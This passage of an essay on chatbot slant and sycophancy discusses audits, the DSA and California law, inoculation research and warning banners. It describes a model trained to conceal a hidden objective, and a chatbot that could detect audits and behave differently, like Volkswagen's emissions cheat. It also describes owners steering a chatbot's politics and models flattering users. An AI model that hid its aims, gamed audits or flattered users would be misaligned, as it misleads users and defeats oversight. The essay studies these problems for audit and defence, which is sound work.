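Access to a model's internals and training data helps auditors who don't know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated it. The three with this access all found the objective, while the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not. The sample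 was small, and the teams knew they were looking for something suspicious, which an ordinary auditor might not know.

Published code can be a poor substitute for such access. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) found that Grok can attach 13 labels to every post in X's ranking system, including one for whether the post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label is only for metrics, and nothing in the released code uses it for ranking. But X left out the settings that determine which of Grok's labels affect the live feed, so the auditors could not rule out that the political label does.

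The same code can log how many left- and right-leaning posts X serves to each user, although the logging is off by default. Such logs would help an auditor measure slant. They would also record each person's political exposure, which is sensitive, so a rule requiring them would need strict limits on who could see them.

Even a clear technical result doesn't establish a motive. An engineer might have restored an old instruction by accident, and an owner might have chosen a reward signal because it favoured one side. Emails, launch notes and sometimes public statements can help establish the motive, though most owners who wanted to steer users would probably be more discreet than Elon Musk was about Grok. After Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk promised to fix the answer by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, a concern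 of Musk's (Here & Now, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

### What the law lets auditors see

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks. The audit can reveal a careless risk assessment, such as TikTok's use of removed videos to rate the danger of permitted ones. However, it doesn't necessarily measure how the recommender affects users.

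Under a separate provision, approved researchers can request unpublished data to study systemic risks. The Commission's rules give A/B test results as an example of such data, and these results could be valuable evidence of drift. A company can object that it doesn't hold the data or that sharing them would expose trade secrets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* notes that researchers' bot audits can also check the reports that companies commission.

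California's SB 1119 (text in CalMatters, 2026) requires audits of companion chatbots that children can use. From July 2027, operators must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot. Operators that rely only on public benchmarks must justify doing so. The first audit is due by January 2029 or before the chatbot's release, whichever is later, with further audits every two years. Companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032, which may leave out many small companion apps.

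The audit examines the operator's internal controls more than the effects on children. The auditor gets the documents reasonably needed for the audit and reports whether the operator has adopted and followed policies to comply with the law. Among other things, the law requires the operator to take reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The auditor must describe how the operator tested these measures, but the law doesn't expressly require the auditor to repeat the tests, and it doesn't require anyone to measure changes in children's opinions. It covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, and harm involving privacy or discrimination.

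The duty to keep records may matter more than the audit for tracing causes. Operators must keep the documents available to the auditor for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. If those documents include old reward signals and launch tests, an investigator could use them long after the company had replaced a chatbot to reconstruct how it came to flatter children.

### Who pays the auditor

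Under both laws, the company pays its auditor, who may want to be hired again. The DSA bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with the same company and restricts related consulting work. California relies on a companion bill, AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

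Evidence from pollution audits suggests that it matters a great deal who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Auditors whom factories had chosen and paid tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits could copy all three changes, although a repeat test is harder to interpret when experts disagree about what counts as flattery.

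### Passing the test and failing the user

An audit is useful only if the system treats the auditor like any other user. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and pollute less during them. A chatbot's owner could similarly tell it to give balanced answers whenever a conversation looked like an audit. Drift can cause the same problem without anyone intending it. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot that ended up misbehaving with only a few users.

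Auditors may also test the wrong product. An auditor who tried only Grok's more neutral business version, for instance, would have missed the slant of the version on X. Results can also depend on the language used. Timoneda cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but only 19% of those asked in English. Auditors can reduce these problems by running unannounced tests through ordinary accounts and by studying real conversations that users agree to share.

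### Between audits, and after them

xAI's prompts of 16 May, 6 July, 11 July and 15 July 2025 would all fit between two of California's biennial audits. The law requires an extra audit before a substantial modification, but only if the operator's own assessment shows a higher risk to children. An update like GPT-4o's might not have triggered one, because the company had no sycophancy test among its launch requirements and its other results looked good.

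Continuous tests such as Kröger and Barkett's would shorten the gap, but they need an archive because companies withdraw old models. Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because the February conversations had been saved, and nobody can query Grok 3 any more. A regulator could require companies to keep retired versions and their prompts available to approved auditors for a few years.

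Somebody also has to act on the findings. Under the DSA, a company that receives a critical audit has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. The report must explain why the company won't follow any it rejects and describe any alternative measures. The Commission can then investigate and impose fines, though this may take years. In California, the public sees only a high-level summary from the operator, and the attorney general can obtain the full report only for cause. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one, so the penalties cover drift that a careful company would have prevented.

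A newspaper or a university has no such powers. If a slant was accidental, its audit can embarrass the company into fixing it. But an owner who wanted the slant may read the results as a sign that it worked.

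## Teaching users to resist: inoculation, warnings and literacy

If the company that owns the news assistant ignores an audit, users can still defend themselves. Psychologists have spent decades teaching people to resist propaganda, and some of those lessons might also help people resist a chatbot's influence. Users can learn them without proof of what the company intended.

### How inoculation works

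The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in 1961 by analogy with vaccines, as *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) recounts. A weakened virus prompts the body to make antibodies, and McGuire thought a weakened argument could prompt people to prepare a defence. A lesson for people about to hear a lot about the driving charge might go like this:

1. **Threat.** A warning tells them that someone will try to mislead them, which should motivate them to resist.
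2. **Weakened example.** They see a mild version of the trick, such as the headline "Heartless council robs widow".
3. **Refutation.** The lesson explains that the headline provokes anger and leaves out what the charge is for.
4. **Practice.** They take apart another headline themselves, or write a misleading one. In the online game Bad News, players spread joke misinformation on a simulated social network.

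Some lessons rebut a specific claim, for example that the charge costs a commuter £2,000 a year. Others teach users to recognise a manipulation technique, such as emotional language, that could appear in a story on any topic.

### How long the protection lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five trials with 11,759 people. In the first, people read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about climate change. Those who read only the petition lowered their estimate of scientific agreement from 84% to 80%. Those who read a lesson first raised theirs from 85% to 92%, so the lesson seems to have informed people as well as protected them.

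The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The trials measured different things, so the figures show how each lesson's effect faded, but not which lesson worked best.

| Lesson | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about climate science | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |
| Short video on emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

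The evidence on videos is mixed, because the researchers also report that the videos' effects lost significance within two weeks without a reminder. The text's effect may have lasted longer because it dealt with one specific claim.

People's memory of the lesson predicted how long its effect lasted. A second video that explained the trick again raised the effect at 29 days to 0.44, while one that only repeated the warning about the threat left it at 0.26. This suggests that warning labels on chatbots may not have a lasting effect, because they usually only warn of a threat.

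### Better judgement or more distrust

A lesson can help people catch more false stories simply by making them doubt everything. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains how psychologists separate the two effects with signal detection theory, a method that came out of studies of wartime radar operators. If *H* is the share of false stories that someone calls false, and *F* is the share of true stories that they wrongly call false, their ability to tell the two apart is

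*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose a lesson raises *H* from 60% to 80% but also raises *F* from 20% to 40%. Then *d*′ is 1.1 both before and after, so people have become more suspicious and no more discerning. If only 5 stories in 100 are false, they will catch one more false story and reject 19 more true ones.

Two critics, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham, reanalysed five inoculation experiments in this way in 2023 and found more distrust but no better discrimination. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports much the same from separate data. Inoculation researchers Simchon, Zipori and colleagues replied in 2025 with *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos improved discrimination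 without a general rise in distrust.

Researchers still disagree about how well inoculation works. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training mainly made people more likely to call things false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability to tell true from false, so some mistakes may come from lack of effort.

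Stafford points out that the 33 experiments all come from the proponents' own research group, so a shared flaw, such as unrealistically obvious fake headlines, would affect the whole result. But *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, which covers 42 studies, found that inoculated people believed misinformation less (−0.36) and real information slightly more (0.20). General distrust can't explain the increased belief in real information. People probably do learn to spot the tricks they are taught, but it is less clear how much this helps with ordinary news. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson about accuracy improved people's judgement of only one of four kinds of statement, and only by 0.11.

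Extra distrust has a downside, because most people are already fairly good at telling true news from false and err towards doubt. Pfänder and Altay's (2025) *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined 67 papers covering 194,438 people. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, and were better at recognizing false stories as false than true stories as true.

### Warning people that a chatbot wants to persuade them

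People tend to resist persuasion when they notice someone attempting it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes two studies in which people talked to a chatbot that argued against their political views. A short general warning about AI persuasion made them less susceptible. In the second study, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take.

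*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a much more detailed warning on 1,500 people in the UK. One group read on a card that they were talking to an AI. Another saw the same card with the chatbot's instructions quoted on it, including the position it would argue for, its persuasive method and an order to conceal its goal. Disclosing the chatbot's intent made it less persuasive.

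These results are encouraging for deliberate steering, but the detailed card depends on the operator's honesty. An owner who tells the news assistant to hide its slant won't show users that instruction above the chat, and even a legal duty to disclose it works only if the owner complies. A general warning doesn't need the owner's cooperation, but it doesn't tell users which way to correct for the slant.

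Teaching users about manipulative techniques may help less than warning them about motive, because a chatbot can change people's policy views using few crude tricks, as in the Google DeepMind experiments.

If an operator only wants users to keep returning, there are no persuasive instructions for a card to quote. The card could still truthfully say that the assistant tends to agree with its users, which is close to the warning that researchers have tested against flattery.

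### Labels that name only the author

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to do very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), short messages about public policies moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 percentage points. Some readers saw a label naming an AI or a human as the author, and 94.6% of them believed it. The labels did not significantly change how far readers' views moved, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it. This makes sense, because readers can't tell whether an argument is sound just from knowing whether an AI or a person wrote it.

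Labels can also mislead people about unlabelled items. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews evidence that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people trust the others more, even after someone explains how the labelling works. If regulators required warnings only on the most sycophantic chatbots, users might conclude that the rest were impartial.

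### Warning people about flattery

The most direct test of a warning against sycophancy comes from Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They recruited people who had been in an interpersonal dispute, such as one about excluding somebody, and had them discuss it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The 2,610 participants fell into four groups, which differed only in the banner above the chat:

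- One group saw no banner.
- The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- The sycophancy banner said that the chatbot was AI and might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The impact banner added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The basic banner had no significant effect on anything. The table compares the other two with no banner, in standard deviations.

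| Outcome | Sycophancy banner | Impact banner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of its answers | Not significant | −0.14 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | Not significant | Not significant |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
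| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Warned users thought less of the chatbot than unwarned users did, but they were about as sure that they were right and no more willing to make amends. The researchers call this a gap between perception and influence, and they worry that labels give a false sense of protection.

The trial doesn't rule out that the warnings had some influence. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that 0.15 was the smallest effect that mattered. The 95% confidence interval for the sycophancy banner's effect on people's belief that they were right runs from −0.19 to +0.03, so a benefit of that size is possible. The interval for the impact banner is similar. There is firmer evidence against a benefit of 0.15 in the impact banner's effect on willingness to repair the relationship, where the interval stops at +0.09.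 Because every group talked to the same flattering chatbot, the trial also can't show what share of the flattery's influence a banner removed.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest three explanations. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, which the banners didn't change. People may believe that flattery sways others but not themselves. Or the banner may make people think they understand the system, so they rely on it more. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people even when they recognized it as insincere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take the trial as a reason to change how models behave instead of relying on users.

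The banners might still reduce drift indirectly, since warned users said they were less likely to come back. If a company had to display such a banner whenever its chatbot failed a sycophancy test, flattery would lead to fewer return visits and might no longer do better in A/B tests. But the effect was small, and users only reported what they intended to do.

None of these chatbot experiments shows whether warnings make people more discerning or only more distrustful. Every participant talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade or flatter them, so more distrust was always the right response. To find out, researchers would need to put the same warning on an honest chatbot and see whether people also ignored its good advice.

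### How users notice flattery, and whom they blame

A warning banner leaves out most of what inoculation involves. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that people need to experience AI failures as well as hear about them. Some users already test for such failures themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. One user kept proposing bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it never did. Others rephrased a question to hint at a different answer, pretended to be someone else, or compared ChatGPT's reply with another chatbot's.

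These checks detect different problems. Rephrasing a question, or asking it while posing as someone else, can show that a chatbot is mirroring the user's views, but it can't expose a slant that every user gets. Comparing two companies' chatbots might expose that slant, though not if the problem is flattery that both share.

Users also tried to prevent flattery by writing custom instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them or by asking neutral questions. One recommended asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of mentioning a suspected allergy. Another had learned to skip over the compliments, which saves time but doesn't help if the chatbot has also left out objections to the user's plan.

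Many people saw no need to resist flattery. By a rough keyword count, people expressed positive feelings about flattery or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions, and serious concern in about 9%. Some users dealing with trauma or isolation said that ChatGPT's validation had helped them. Teaching these users that all agreement is a trick would probably put them off, and might be wrong about what they needed.

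The users disagreed about what causes the flattery. Some called it a by-product of training on human ratings. Many thought OpenAI had designed it to keep people engaged, and one cited a line in an old system prompt about matching the user's "vibe". Others blamed users for rewarding praise or asking contradictory questions. The checks they use work the same way whatever the cause.

The study can't show how common this vigilance is, because forum members are unusually interested in chatbots and people who never noticed the flattery had no reason to post about it. It also didn't test whether noticing the flattery protected anyone, and the banner trial gives some reason to doubt that it did.

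### Training the algorithm back

Users of a recommender can go further and try to change what it shows them. Someone who wants fewer stories about furious drivers could refuse to open them and hope the system learns. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much foresight this takes.

In the model, a user decides rationally whether to open a story, but impulse determines how long they stay. A balanced report is worth *R* to the user and a furious story is worth a smaller amount, *r*. The furious story holds people longer, so a system that maximizes engagement recommends it. In the hard case, other users' behaviour has already tilted the system towards furious stories. A user can keep accepting them and get *r* every time, or refuse one, get nothing from that recommendation, and receive balanced reports from then on.

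If each later recommendation counts γ times as much as the one before it, accepting is worth *r*/(1 − γ) and refusing is worth γ*R*/(1 − γ). Refusing therefore pays only if γ is greater than *r*/*R*. Writing the user's planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), the condition becomes

horizon > *R* / (*R* − *r*).

If a balanced report is worth 10 points and a furious story 8, the user has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead for resisting the story to be worthwhile, or more than 20 if the story is worth 9.5. Users who don't look that far ahead give in, and the system in effect trains them.

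A small button for signalling disinterest helps, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Let *c* be the cost of a click, and let *q* be the time people spend on a balanced report divided by the time they spend on a furious one. When *c* is small enough, the condition becomes

horizon > [*R* − (*qr* − *c*)] / (*R* − *r*).

In this model, the button helps least against the most gripping content. With *R* = 10, *r* = 8, *q* = ½ and *c* = 1, it lowers the required horizon from 5 to 3.5, but only to 4.85 if furious stories hold people's attention ten times as long and a click subtracts half a point.

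Shirali assumes that users know what each story is worth to them and that their interests stay fixed during a session. Preference drift undermines this defence. As a user comes to enjoy furious stories more, *r* rises towards *R* and the required horizon grows. Once *r* exceeds *R*, the user no longer wants to do any retraining.

The system also has to keep responding to users' refusals. According to the European Commission, TikTok's system didn't keep responding to its "not interested" button. An owner who puts the same slant in everyone's feed can ignore refusals altogether, and then users' only option is to leave.

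### Who should carry the burden

Literacy has a practical advantage over most other remedies because it does not require anyone to prove intent, see the company's records or agree on a definition of manipulation. A teacher can show a class how a chatbot changes its answer when the question hints at a preference, and pupils can then try the same test on a foreign service that local regulators cannot reach.

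The main objection to teaching users to resist is that it makes them responsible for a problem that operators create and could fix more easily. One reward signal can make a chatbot flatter millions of people. Giving ten million of them a five-minute refresher every month would take ten million hours a year. The children and distressed people most at risk may also be the least able to use the training. A company could also point to its warning banner when someone complains, even if the banner changed nobody's decisions.

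This is a good argument against relying on literacy alone, but a weaker one against teaching it. Schools can teach it while regulators pursue companies. Users who recognize flattery may also report it sooner, as the complaints about GPT-4o suggest.

Who writes the lessons also matters, because an operator that wants to steer people could teach them to distrust its critics and call that media literacy. For example, Grok's July 2025 prompt included the assumption that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. A course built on that assumption would make people warier of the reporters who were documenting Grok's slant.
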